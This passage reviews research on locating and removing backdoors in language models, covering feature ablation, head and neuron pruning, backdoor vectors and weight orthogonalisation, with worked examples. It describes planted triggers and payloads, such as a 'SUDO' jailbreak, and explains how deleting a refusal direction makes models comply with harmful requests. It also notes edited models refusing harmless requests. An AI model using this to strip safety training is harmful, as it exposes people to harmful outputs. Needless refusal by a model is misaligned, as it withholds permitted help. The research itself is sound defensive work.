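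*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

One attention feature was active on 99% of French triggers, but 79% of its activations were on other text, so its F1 was only 0.35. Even a perfect F1 of 1.0 doesn't prove that a feature recognises the exact phrase, because none of the three sets was designed to contain similar Latin phrases.

The next step was to remove the best features and see whether the model still switched language. For a set *S* of up to ten features, Antoun and colleagues replaced the original activation with

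*x̂ without S = b + the sum of hⱼdⱼ over all features j not in S*

Inserting the SAE can break the backdoor even if no feature is removed, because **x̂** only approximates **x**. They therefore counted a result as valid only if the model, with the complete SAE in place, still switched to the target language on at least half of the triggered prompts. They then measured how much further the switching rate fell when they removed *S*.

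Of eight tests on the residual stream in layer 15 (four SAEs, each with both triggers), four failed the rule. In the two failed tests with the French trigger, inserting the SAE had already reduced the French rate to zero, so without the rule they would have looked like perfect removals.

### Detection without control

In layer 15, the middle of the model, all three kinds of SAE contained features that detected the French trigger almost perfectly. But only the residual-stream features gave any useful control over the payload. The rates below are the share of 100 triggered prompts that the model continued in French, first with the complete SAE and then without the selected features:

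| Features removed | Best F1 | French rate before | French rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MLP, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

These runs were selected from a large search, but the gap between 0.82 and 0.03 is much too wide to come from a lucky choice of run. With the German trigger, removing features from the same residual-stream SAE reduced the German rate from 0.92 to zero.

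In the toy network, a neuron can detect the trigger perfectly without affecting the output. If we add a neuron *d* that computes the same thing as *g* but has an outgoing weight of zero, it is active on every triggered prompt and on no other. Its F1 is therefore 1.0, yet deleting it changes nothing. Something similar probably happens with the attention output in Gaperon's layer 15. By then the signal has been in the residual stream for several layers, and the attention heads add one more term to a sum that already contains it, so removing their term leaves the rest of the sum in place.

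Another limitation of the perfect attention detector in the table is that it also detects the German trigger, with an F1 of 1.0. The best detector in the successful residual-stream SAE likewise responds to both triggers. Whether such a feature is active therefore can't determine which language the model writes in, so something else has to carry that information. Antoun and colleagues found features that detect both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where they could make the comparison in the 8-billion-parameter model, but none in the 1-billion-parameter model.

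Detecting a behaviour can be possible without being able to control it outside backdoors too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small version of Google's Gemma 2 about real and invented places, people and events. From layer 5 onward, a probe could tell perfectly from the model's activations whether the subject existed. But when the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that separated the two groups, the model made up more answers instead of fewer. For another behaviour, the formatting of computer-readable output, a single direction both detected and controlled the model's choice. The angle between a detecting and a controlling direction did not predict which behaviours are easy to control, though the researchers had hoped it would, so one has to try the intervention to find out.

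Antoun and colleagues conclude that features in a backdoor can have three roles. A *detector* is active when the trigger is present. A *carrier* transmits the signal to later layers, so removing it stops the payload. A *readout* feature reflects an output that is already determined. These roles can overlap. The features they removed so successfully from the residual stream were also excellent detectors.

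### Why late features only record the outcome

The last row of the table shows the best feature in layer 31, the final layer. It was active on 95% of French triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers. It mostly promoted common French function words, so it would also be active in ordinary French text. Removing it and the two other candidates in that layer did not reduce the French rate, and adding them to ordinary English prompts produced French at most 3% of the time.

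By this point the last MLP has turned the trigger's signal into scores for French words, in the same form as when the model writes French for any other reason. Three features account for only part of those scores, which may be why the model still writes French without those features.

Methods that need less compute can miss this distinction. Researchers often estimate a feature's importance by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which avoids testing every feature separately. On this measure, the best feature in layer 31 ranked among the top 20 for 92% of the prompts. It contributes to the French words, but an engineer can't use it to stop them.

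### Suppressing is easier than inducing

Antoun and colleagues also tried to produce the payload without the trigger, by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model continued ordinary English prompts. One feature from the SAE that had suppressed French so well made the model continue 89% of the prompts in French. No feature from that SAE produced German, even though removing its features had stopped the German trigger completely. In a sweep across all layers, the best rate was 54% for French and 1% for German.

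They suggest that the model saw too little German in training for a single direction to make it write in German. This is less convincing given another of their results, in which a feature from a different SAE, trained on text without triggers, made the model continue 93% of ordinary prompts in German. A single direction can evidently be enough, but the best trigger detectors in the SAE used to stop the German trigger did not provide such a direction. If those detectors mainly represent the presence of a Latin trigger, adding one of them may not specify German.

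An intervention can also induce a behaviour more reliably than it suppresses it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studied language control in several families of models, found that adding a language direction reliably changed the output language, but removing the direction did not completely erase the language. Suppressing the payload is enough to disarm a backdoor, but an engineer who can induce the payload and not suppress it has probably found only one of several routes that produce it.

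### How much depends on having the trigger

The results were much weaker when the SAEs were trained on fewer triggers. With the ordinary training mix, the largest valid drop in layer 15 was 0.38 for French and 0.05 for German, compared with 0.79 and 0.92 with the enriched mix.

The team also trained SAEs on text without any triggers, to approximate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the phrase. Some features in layer 15 still detected the triggers fairly well, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the residual-stream SAEs whose features could induce each language failed the validity rule, because inserting them reduced the French rate to 16% and the German rate to zero. In layer 26 some ablations were valid, but removing the features only reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. The team also had an advantage that such an auditor would lack,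 because they used triggered prompts to choose which features to remove.

Model size is another obstacle. Antoun and colleagues tried to train SAEs on the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon, using several layers and settings, but training was unreliable and further attempts were too expensive. Their evidence therefore comes from models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those that worry developers most.

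It is also unclear what side effects the successful ablation would have. The team tested it on triggered prompts, but a permanent repair would have to run the SAE, or some equivalent edit, on every prompt. Some runs showed signs of damage. In another French test, removing the features reduced the share of French continuations from 89% to 28%, but only 47% were in English, and the language classifier assigned the remaining quarter to neither language. In the best run, 89% were in English.

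### Does the location tell an engineer where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the place where a model stores a fact is not necessarily the place to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly, and used activation patching with noise to measure how strongly each layer's MLP carried each fact. Then they edited one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

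The patching results were almost useless for predicting which edits would work. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between patching results and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%. Across all the tasks and editing methods tested, including erasing a fact, which might seem closer to what patching measures, patching explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

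Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, patching shows where the model carries a fact, which may not be the best place to change its answer. This makes the result less discouraging for removal than it looks, because overriding a fact is different from removing it. A model that gives the new answer may still contain the old one, just as a model with a suppressed backdoor may still contain the circuit.

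Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) built their reply, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, on this distinction. They edited facts stored in three models about which sports certain athletes play. They changed either the components with the largest measured effect on the answer or the MLP layers that look up the sport when the model reads the athlete's name. They then retrained the models on half of the original facts. The models recovered up to 63% of the other half after the first kind of edit, but only about 20% after the second. Components with a large effect on the answer often just turn a stored fact into output, much like the readout features in Gaperon's last layer, so editing them leaves the fact itself in the model.

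A successful edit is also poor evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) first confirmed that simple edits to 16 chosen attention heads made a model more truthful, while the same edits to random heads often did nothing. But when they optimised the edits, random heads worked just as well. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone matched the effect of fine-tuning heads throughout the model. The ablations in Gaperon are less open to this objection, because they only delete something and can't add a new instruction that overrides the backdoor.

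*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers patching picked out matched the best layers to edit closely in one model (a correlation of 0.98), but much less closely in another (0.33).

In all these studies, nobody knows where the model really stores the information. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and let each group of profiles change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Judged by the models' outputs, existing methods for making a model forget the details looked successful, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method restricted to the right weights erased the details well and resisted those attacks.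 Knowing the location therefore helps, at least for facts that training has confined to known weights. The location of Gaperon's backdoors is not known in this way, because its pretraining could spread them over the whole network.

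## Switching off neurons, heads and modules

The most direct way to cut a trigger circuit is to switch off the parts that seem to belong to it. Researchers have tried this with single neurons, attention heads and whole MLP layers. They usually judge the result by the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. The ASR often falls sharply, but it is much less clear how often the model goes back to normal.

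### Silent neurons in image and speech classifiers

The backdoor neuron in the first toy network is zero on every clean prompt, so an engineer could remove it without knowing the trigger by running the network on clean prompts and deleting any neuron that stays at zero. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried this on three backdoored classifiers in *Fine-Pruning*. A face recogniser identified anyone who wore a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech recogniser reported the next digit up when a recording contained a certain noise pattern. A traffic-sign detector misread signs that had a Post-it note on them.

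The researchers ran clean inputs through each network and recorded the average activity of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, which detects local patterns. Then they deleted neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4%. The first deletions had no effect, because those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next neurons responded only to the trigger, and deleting them cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The rate fell only after 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

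An attacker who expects pruning can get around it. Liu and colleagues trained the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. When they then pruned the face recogniser, its accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23% before the backdoor weakened. For speech, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the backdoor had its own neurons.

They responded by pruning the network and then retraining it briefly on clean inputs, a combination they call fine-pruning. Pruning removes the neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, which retraining on those inputs cannot change. Retraining then changes the active ones that remain. Against both kinds of attack, fine-pruning reduced the ASR to 0% for faces and to 2% or less for speech. For traffic signs the ASR was still 29% and 37%, but there any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. Accuracy on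 clean inputs hardly changed.

Retraining without pruning left the ordinary speech backdoor at 44% and the traffic-sign backdoor at 92%, as expected if clean inputs never activate the backdoor neurons. But it completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, so clean training must have changed some part of that circuit. Neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs therefore can't be the whole explanation.

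*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) still uses fine-pruning as a baseline for models that process both images and text, where it lowered clean models' accuracy on questions about images by at most half a point. Fine-pruning is less suited to language models, because many of their neurons use smooth functions that rarely output exactly zero. A backdoor may also run through components that have ordinary functions, such as the Gaperon trigger heads, which Lasnier and colleagues found were also active in normal French and German.

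Isolated circuits are possible in a modern language model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model in which a harmful payload depends on seven nearly silent neurons out of more than 12,000 in the final MLP. The payload appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the clean ones. Anyone who knew which seven neurons to delete could presumably remove it with little effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. Zeng and colleagues note that low activity makes such neurons candidates for pruning, but doesn't establish whether a given pruning rule would remove the payload. The circuit was designed to be small and nearly silent, so it is poor evidence about where ordinary training would put one.

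### Replacing a module with a simpler one

Deleting a whole MLP layer removes everything the layer does. Lamparth and Reuel, who had traced their backdoors mainly to the early MLPs, tried to keep part of the layer's work by putting a much simpler module in its place:

*replacement(**h**) = σ₁(**a₁**·**h**)**a₁** + σ₂(**a₂**·**h**)**a₂***

Here **h** is the vector that enters the module, and **a₁** and **a₂** are the directions along which the original module's outputs vary most. The replacement measures how far **h** points along each direction and outputs a multiple of that direction. The engineer can adjust only the strengths *σ₁* and *σ₂*. The replacement is a matrix of rank 2, which means all its outputs lie in a plane.

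In the simplest toy model of positive and negative words, a single direction was enough to reproduce the backdoor. After the trigger, an average of 35% of the ten most likely next words were negative, both with the original first MLP and with its replacement. Turning the strength down to 60% of its fitted value reduced that share to zero. The model still responded normally to the other word pairs in the test, but its prediction loss worsened from 5.46 to 5.96.

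The method worked less well on GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters. For this model, Lamparth and Reuel measured the ASR as the average probability of toxic text according to a classifier. It was only 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor was weak even before any edit. Replacing the outputs of the second and third MLPs with their averages lowered the ASR with the trigger to 0.12. The low-rank replacements lowered it to 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the strengths, and slightly raised the loss, from 3.25 to about 3.35. Replacing only the first MLP's outputs with their average reduced toxicity to zero, but the model then stopped writing coherent text.

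Lamparth and Reuel also tried to prevent the backdoor from forming by freezing one MLP while they fine-tuned the model on poisoned text. This lowered the score to between 0.12 and 0.14 with no loss of performance. Freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 worked about as well as freezing layer 2, although switching off modules beyond the eighth layer had hardly affected the finished backdoor. The best place to block a backdoor during training may therefore be quite different from where it ends up.

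### Scoring attention heads

Yu and colleagues made a bolder claim in *Backdoor Attribution*: switching off about 3% of a model's attention heads can reduce the ASR by more than 90%. Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later conference version, repeat it. They fine-tuned three backdoors into each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- **Label change:** lines of old verse around a news article make the model classify sports news as world news.
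- **Fixed refusal:** the words "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request make it answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."
- **Jailbreak:** the word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes it comply.

Yu and colleagues first trained probes to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using the residual stream at the last token. From the first layer onward, the probes were right 90 to 100% of the time. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, and beyond layer 17, probes transferred well between all the remaining layers. They conclude that the model gradually refines a "backdoor feature" until it reaches a stable form. But a triggered prompt also contains extra words, and a probe could learn to recognise those even in a model with no backdoor, so the causal tests are better evidence.

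For these, the researchers averaged each head's output at the last token over a set of triggered prompts. They pasted this average into runs on clean prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the payload became:

*score = P(payload | clean prompt, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(payload | clean prompt)^(1/n)*

The payload has *n* tokens, and taking the *n*th root of its probability gives a typical probability per token. Without the root, a long payload would always look extremely unlikely. If a head raises the typical probability from 0.1 to 0.3, it scores 0.2 on that prompt, and its final score is the average over all prompts. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had used almost the same procedure to find heads that carry information about ordinary tasks.

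The score tests whether a head is sufficient to help produce the payload. To check whether the heads are also necessary, Yu and colleagues set the outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero and ran the triggered prompts again. The ASR is in percent, and the last column gives its relative fall with 32 heads off:

| Model and backdoor | No heads off | 8 off | 16 off | 32 off | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
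| Llama, label change | 100.0 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 | 90% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 | 30% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.78 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 | 95% |
| Qwen, label change | 91.94 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 | 67% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 | 9% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.91 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 | 31% |

The headline figure holds for two of the six cases, both on Llama. One of them barely meets it, and the test was probably small, since every label-change percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/62. The fixed refusal persisted on both models, and on Qwen it even became more common when 32 heads were cut instead of 16.

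In Llama, switching off eight of about a thousand heads stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the label change barely weakened until 16 were off. Evidently, one backdoor can be spread across more heads than another, even in the same model fine-tuned in the same way.

### Subtracting the backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues also subtracted their backdoor vector, the sum of the 32 best heads' average outputs, from the residual stream. At the layer where this worked best, the attack success rate on Llama fell to 1.6% for the label change, 4.7% for the fixed refusal and 0.4% for the jailbreak. On Qwen it fell to 0%, 25% and 56% respectively. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads lowered it by at most about ten percentage points, so the choice of heads matters.

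Adding the vector to clean prompts also set off the payload in 27 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and backdoor. Again, adding and subtracting the vector were not always equally effective. On Qwen, adding it triggered the fixed refusal on 48% of clean prompts, while the refusal still appeared on 25% of triggered prompts after subtracting it.

Subtracting a vector that combines the contributions of 32 heads reduced Llama's fixed refusal to 4.7%, whereas switching off the same heads left it at 69.5%. Subtraction probably does more than undo the work of those heads, because it removes contributions from different layers all at one point, and every later layer then reacts to the altered stream. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that these heads make up the circuit than success from switching them off would be.

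It would also be awkward as a permanent repair. If the trigger adds a signal of strength 5 to the stream and clean prompts have none, subtracting 5 on every prompt corrects the triggered ones but leaves −5 in the others. Editing the weights along a direction, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) does, avoids that offset.

### Whether the answers were good again

In 2026 an independent researcher repeated the fixed-refusal experiments with the original code and got similar ASRs. With 32 heads switched off, the ASR on requests that the models had not seen in training was 65% for Llama and 74% for Qwen. The odd increase on Qwen between 16 and 32 heads did not recur.

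The researcher then checked whether the models had gone back to answering the requests. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers into four groups: good, strange (a suitable answer with typos or irrelevant additions), wrong, and refused. This changed the result for Llama, because the original ASR counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact refusal sentence. With 32 heads off, 58 of the 256 answers contained some variation on "We are sorry", and the original measure counted these as successful removals. Once the judge counted every refusal, the backdoor still worked on about 99% of triggered prompts, so the removal was about 1% successful, not 30% as first measured.

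On Qwen, switching off heads restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones. Both models got worse on clean prompts and began to refuse harmless requests. This damage appeared at the same number of heads as the improvement on triggered prompts, or at fewer, so no number of heads gave either model the improvement without the damage. Qwen's clean answers got worse once two heads were off, while its attack success rate did not change until four were.

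Deleting backdoor heads by setting their outputs to zero makes a model refuse ordinary requests, possibly because zero differs from the heads' usual outputs on clean prompts. If a head outputs −1 on clean prompts and +1 on triggered ones, setting it to zero moves its output on every clean prompt halfway towards the triggered value. Replacing the output with its average over clean prompts would avoid this, and the researcher suggests trying an average in future work.

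The backdoor vector also looked worse under the new measure. Layer 20 was the best place to subtract it from Llama when judged by ASR, but 69.5% of the answers there were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals. Using ASR had therefore overstated the method's success and led to the wrong choice of layer.

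To put the two measures on the same scale, the researcher defined a *behavioural attack success rate*:

*behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)*

The behavioural ASR divides by the expected share of good answers because a model with 7 billion parameters makes mistakes anyway. After the best subtraction, Llama gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, against an expected 65.63%, so its behavioural ASR was 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%. It had been 100% before the subtraction, so the method undid about 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with 95% as measured by the ordinary ASR. For Qwen, the success rate fell from 75% to 28%.

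These figures come from one type of backdoor in two fairly old models. Exact matching also misses a payload most easily when it is a fixed sentence, so the gap between the two measures could be smaller for other backdoors. The AI judge seems to have been reliable. It agreed with the researcher's hand labels on 256 of 280 answers, and when the researcher rechecked the other 24, they attributed 13 of the disagreements to errors by the judge.

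A more serious limitation is that the behavioural ASR doesn't distinguish between answers that are bad because the payload survived in another form and answers that are bad because the intervention damaged the model. A low value means both are rare, but a high value could mean that the engineer cut too little or too much. The separate counts of refusals and wrong answers are more useful for telling which.

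### Other ways to reach a low ASR

The loophole depends on how researchers define attack success for each payload. For the label change, Yu and colleagues counted how often the model classified sports news as world news, so the defence would appear to work even if the model called it business news or wrote nonsense. For the jailbreak, they counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Nonsense would usually count as a successful attack under that test, which makes the fall in Llama's attack success rate to 3.52% more convincing. But a model that refused every request, harmless ones included, would also appear to be fixed, with a rate of 0%.

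Attempted removal can also replace one wrong answer with another. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, studied gradient ascent, a removal method that trains a model away from the payload. After the basic form of this method, the trigger pushed inputs into a different wrong class. An ASR that tracks only the original class would fall even though the trigger still caused errors.

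Adding a measure of general quality helps only if it covers the right prompts. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that compares defences for language models, reports perplexity alongside the attack success rate. Its pruning defence removes half of the weights, so a check for general damage is necessary. But a polite refusal is fluent text, so low perplexity doesn't show that the model has started answering triggered requests again.

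In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *Backdoor Attribution*, gave every neuron a switch. They trained all the switches together so that the remaining network would answer triggered prompts as it answered clean ones, with a penalty for switching off more neurons than necessary. In one variant, they left out the technique that keeps each switch fully on or off during training. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0%, but the model's score on a school mathematics test also fell, from 72.5% to 0%. They attributed the 0% ASR to the model's collapse.

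The full method did much better. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 0.42% of the neurons reduced the success rate of a fixed-refusal backdoor from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. The mathematics score barely changed. The ROUGE score, which measures how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 2.9% to 52.7% on triggered prompts, so the model was no longer just rewording its refusal. On clean prompts it fell from 80.2% to 72.1%, a noticeable loss for a repair meant to affect only the backdoor.

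Training the switches together probably helps because it accounts for heads and neurons that can substitute for one another, which scoring each head separately can't do. When the researchers switched off only attention heads, they needed 3.61% of them, about the same share as in *Backdoor Attribution*, and the refusal fell to 6.6%. The two results come from different Llama models and triggers, so the comparison is rough. Switching off both heads and neurons restored the triggered answers best, with a ROUGE of 74.6%, but lowered the mathematics score to 65.1%.

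Some backdoors were harder to remove. When the trigger was a poetic style and the payload a wrong label, the ASR on Llama fell from 100% to 15.2% on familiar data and to 30.1% on news from another source. A style is a much vaguer trigger than a fixed phrase, and switches trained on one collection of texts may miss some of the ways the model recognises it.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of neurons that could produce the fixed refusal on its own. In Llama this set was about 1.7% of the neurons, four times as many as they had to remove to stop the backdoor. In Qwen3-8B it was almost 7%, compared with 0.18% for removal. We would expect this of an AND gate, because losing any one input turns off its output. Most of the neurons that can produce the payload may therefore still be in the model after a successful cut.

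Choosing which of a model's many neurons to delete is a form of training, and the researchers trained their switches on pairs of triggered and clean prompts. Some of the deletions may therefore compensate for the backdoor without removing its mechanism. The method needed only 100 examples, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance.

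## Removing a direction from the weights

A backdoor that involves thousands of neurons may still depend on a single direction. Later layers receive only the sum of earlier outputs in the residual stream. If the trigger's signal lies along one direction in that sum, an engineer can edit the weights so that no head or neuron writes along it, and leave the rest of their output unchanged. The engineer then doesn't have to choose which heads or neurons to delete.

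Let **r** be such a direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product **r**·**x** gives the strength of the signal in the stream **x**, and this step removes it:

*x′ = x − r(r·x)*

This step doesn't change activations that have no component along **r**, so it avoids the offset that subtracting a fixed vector adds to activations on clean prompts.

An engineer can build the same step into the weights. The attention heads and the MLP in each layer end with an output matrix *W*, which turns their internal activations *z* into the vector *Wz* that they add to the stream. Each column of *W* is one vector that the component can write. Taking away the part of every column that lies along **r** gives

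*W′ = W − r(rᵀW)*

and **r**·(*W′z*) is then zero for every possible *z*. Researchers call this *weight orthogonalisation*. For rare triggers it has an obvious attraction: it holds on every prompt, including those that nobody has tried. But it only blocks one direction, and the payload can still appear if the signal has another route.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, where they used it to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. For each model, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just before the answer began. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

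*r = average over harmful instructions − average over harmless instructions*

Averaging largely cancels out the topics and wording of individual instructions, leaving whatever differs systematically between the two sets. The researchers calculated one such vector for each layer at each of several token positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identified a direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With it added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction from the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing.

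The removal could look much more or less complete depending on the prompt. The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 complied with 62.9% of harmful requests given alone, but with only 4.4% when the model's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions, came before them. An engineer who tested a backdoor repair only with a system prompt, or only without one, could badly misjudge it.

The edit changed scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics by at most 1.5 points in the largest model of each family. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

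Such tests may miss other side effects. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked two models, and versions of them with the refusal direction removed, to predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall each week. Given the same information, the edited versions predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often in one model family and 7.4 points more often in the other. The original models had never refused the task, so lost refusals cannot explain the change. The edited models all came from one online publisher, whose editing method may have contributed.

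Later work also found that refusal does not depend on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and removing one left other components in place. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give longer refusals that included an overview of the topic and an ethical explanation. After the researchers removed the strongest refusal direction, these models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, compared with 14 to 21% for the ordinary versions. The removal also did more damage, lowering Llama-2's score on a general-knowledge test by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 points for the version with short refusals.

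Abu Shairah and colleagues suspect that short, formulaic refusals concentrate their signal in one direction, while longer, more varied refusals spread it across several. Most planted backdoors have a short, fixed payload, so they may be unusually easy to remove by deleting a single direction.

### Finding a backdoor direction

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, applied the method to image classifiers. They averaged the difference between images with the trigger and the same images without it, then removed the resulting direction from the weights. Across 33 models, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models also labelled 64.7% of triggered images correctly, up from 2.1%. Part of the remaining gap with clean images arises because the trigger distorts the image. One kind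 of trigger, a pattern blended into the whole picture, was hard to remove on one dataset. The researchers do not propose the method as a defence, because a defender would rarely know the trigger.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson propose a defence for language models whose trigger is already known. They planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, by pairing three payloads with two triggers. The payloads were the sentence "You are stupid!", a fixed refusal, and a line of code containing a secret key. The triggers were the word "BadMagic" and a line giving the current year.

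To find the backdoor direction, the researchers took 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averaged the residual stream over all response tokens. At each layer, they subtracted the ordinary (trigger-free) average from the triggered one, then removed the part of the difference that pointed along the ordinary average. Otherwise, the cut would also weaken a signal that all ordinary prompts share. For example, if the ordinary average is (10, 0) and the triggered average is (11, 3), the difference is (1, 3), and removing the part along (10, 0) leaves (0, 3). Scaling the result to length 1 gives the backdoor direction **b**.

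Taking the averages from the response mattered. When the researchers used only the last token of the prompt, removing the direction left the insult backdoor in Gemma at 100% and the one in Qwen at 9%. They also translated **b** into the words it promotes. For the insult these included "stupid" and "idiots", and for the code "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with fragments of the trigger such as "Bad" and "MAGIC". Both results suggest that **b** has more to do with producing the payload than with detecting the trigger, so the edited model may still contain much of the detector.

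### Cutting the backdoor without cutting refusal

Removing **b** can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with vectors that change traits such as sycophancy. The more such a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the easier it was to trick the model into answering harmful requests. In five of six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the differences between vectors in how easy the model was to trick.

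Kim and colleagues found that backdoor directions also overlap with refusal, mostly outside the main refusal direction, so they described refusal with four perpendicular directions. One is the average difference between refusing and compliant responses to harmful requests, and the other three capture how that difference varies across pairs of responses. At one middle layer of Gemma, removing the main direction reduced refusals from 95% to 48%, while removing all four reduced them to 18%.

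For the insult backdoor, the cosine similarity between **b** and the main refusal direction was only 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen. With the space spanned by all four directions, it was 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen. A random direction would have a similarity below 0.05. An insult and a refusal may overlap because both take the place of an answer.

Let *R* be the matrix with the four refusal directions as its columns. The protected edit, which the researchers call NEEDLE, starts from the part of **b** that lies outside the refusal space:

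*u = (I − RRᵀ)b*

It then changes each output matrix along **u** instead of **b**:

*W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/|u|²*

An example with one refusal direction shows the difference. Let **b** = (0.8, 0.6, 0), let the refusal direction be (1, 0, 0), and let a weight column be **w** = (1, 1, 1). The column's component along **b** is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

Plain removal subtracts 1.4 times **b**, which gives (−0.12, 0.16, 1). The backdoor component is now zero, but the refusal component has fallen from 1 to −0.12, so this column now slightly weakens refusal instead of strengthening it.

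For the protected edit, **u** is (0, 0.6, 0) and |**u**|² is 0.36. The edit subtracts 1.4/0.36 times **u** and gives (1, −1.33, 1). The backdoor component is again zero, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.33 = 0, and the refusal component is still 1.

The protected edit is the smallest change that meets both conditions, but it is larger than plain removal. It changes the column by 2.33 instead of 1.4, and the whole change is in the second coordinate. If that coordinate also carries something useful, the edit damages it in order to protect refusal.

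If *c* is the cosine similarity between **b** and the refusal space, the protected edit is 1/√(1 − *c*²) times as large as plain removal. This ratio is 1.67 for the example's similarity of 0.8, about 7 for 0.99 and about 22 for 0.999. As **b** approaches the refusal space, the edit grows without limit. If **b** lies entirely inside it, no edit can remove **b** and preserve the refusal space.

### Correcting the layers one by one

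The refusal signal may not survive even if the edit preserves the refusal component of each matrix. Editing layer 12, for example, changes the inputs to layer 13, which may then write more or less along the refusal directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reported a related effect, in which removing one refusal direction changed how strongly later layers represented another, even though the two were perpendicular.

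NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, the researchers ran the partly edited model on stored responses and measured how far its refusal components had drifted from their original values. They then added a correction to the layer's MLP output matrix. In the example, the correction writes along

*v = r − u(b·r)/|u|² = (1, −1.33, 0)*

where **r** is the refusal direction. This vector has a refusal component of 1 and a backdoor component of zero. If the refusal signal has dropped from 3 to 2.7, adding 0.3**v** restores it without bringing back the backdoor. The real correction has to predict the drift from the MLP's internal activations. The researchers fitted it by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, because there were more coefficients to set than examples to fit them to.

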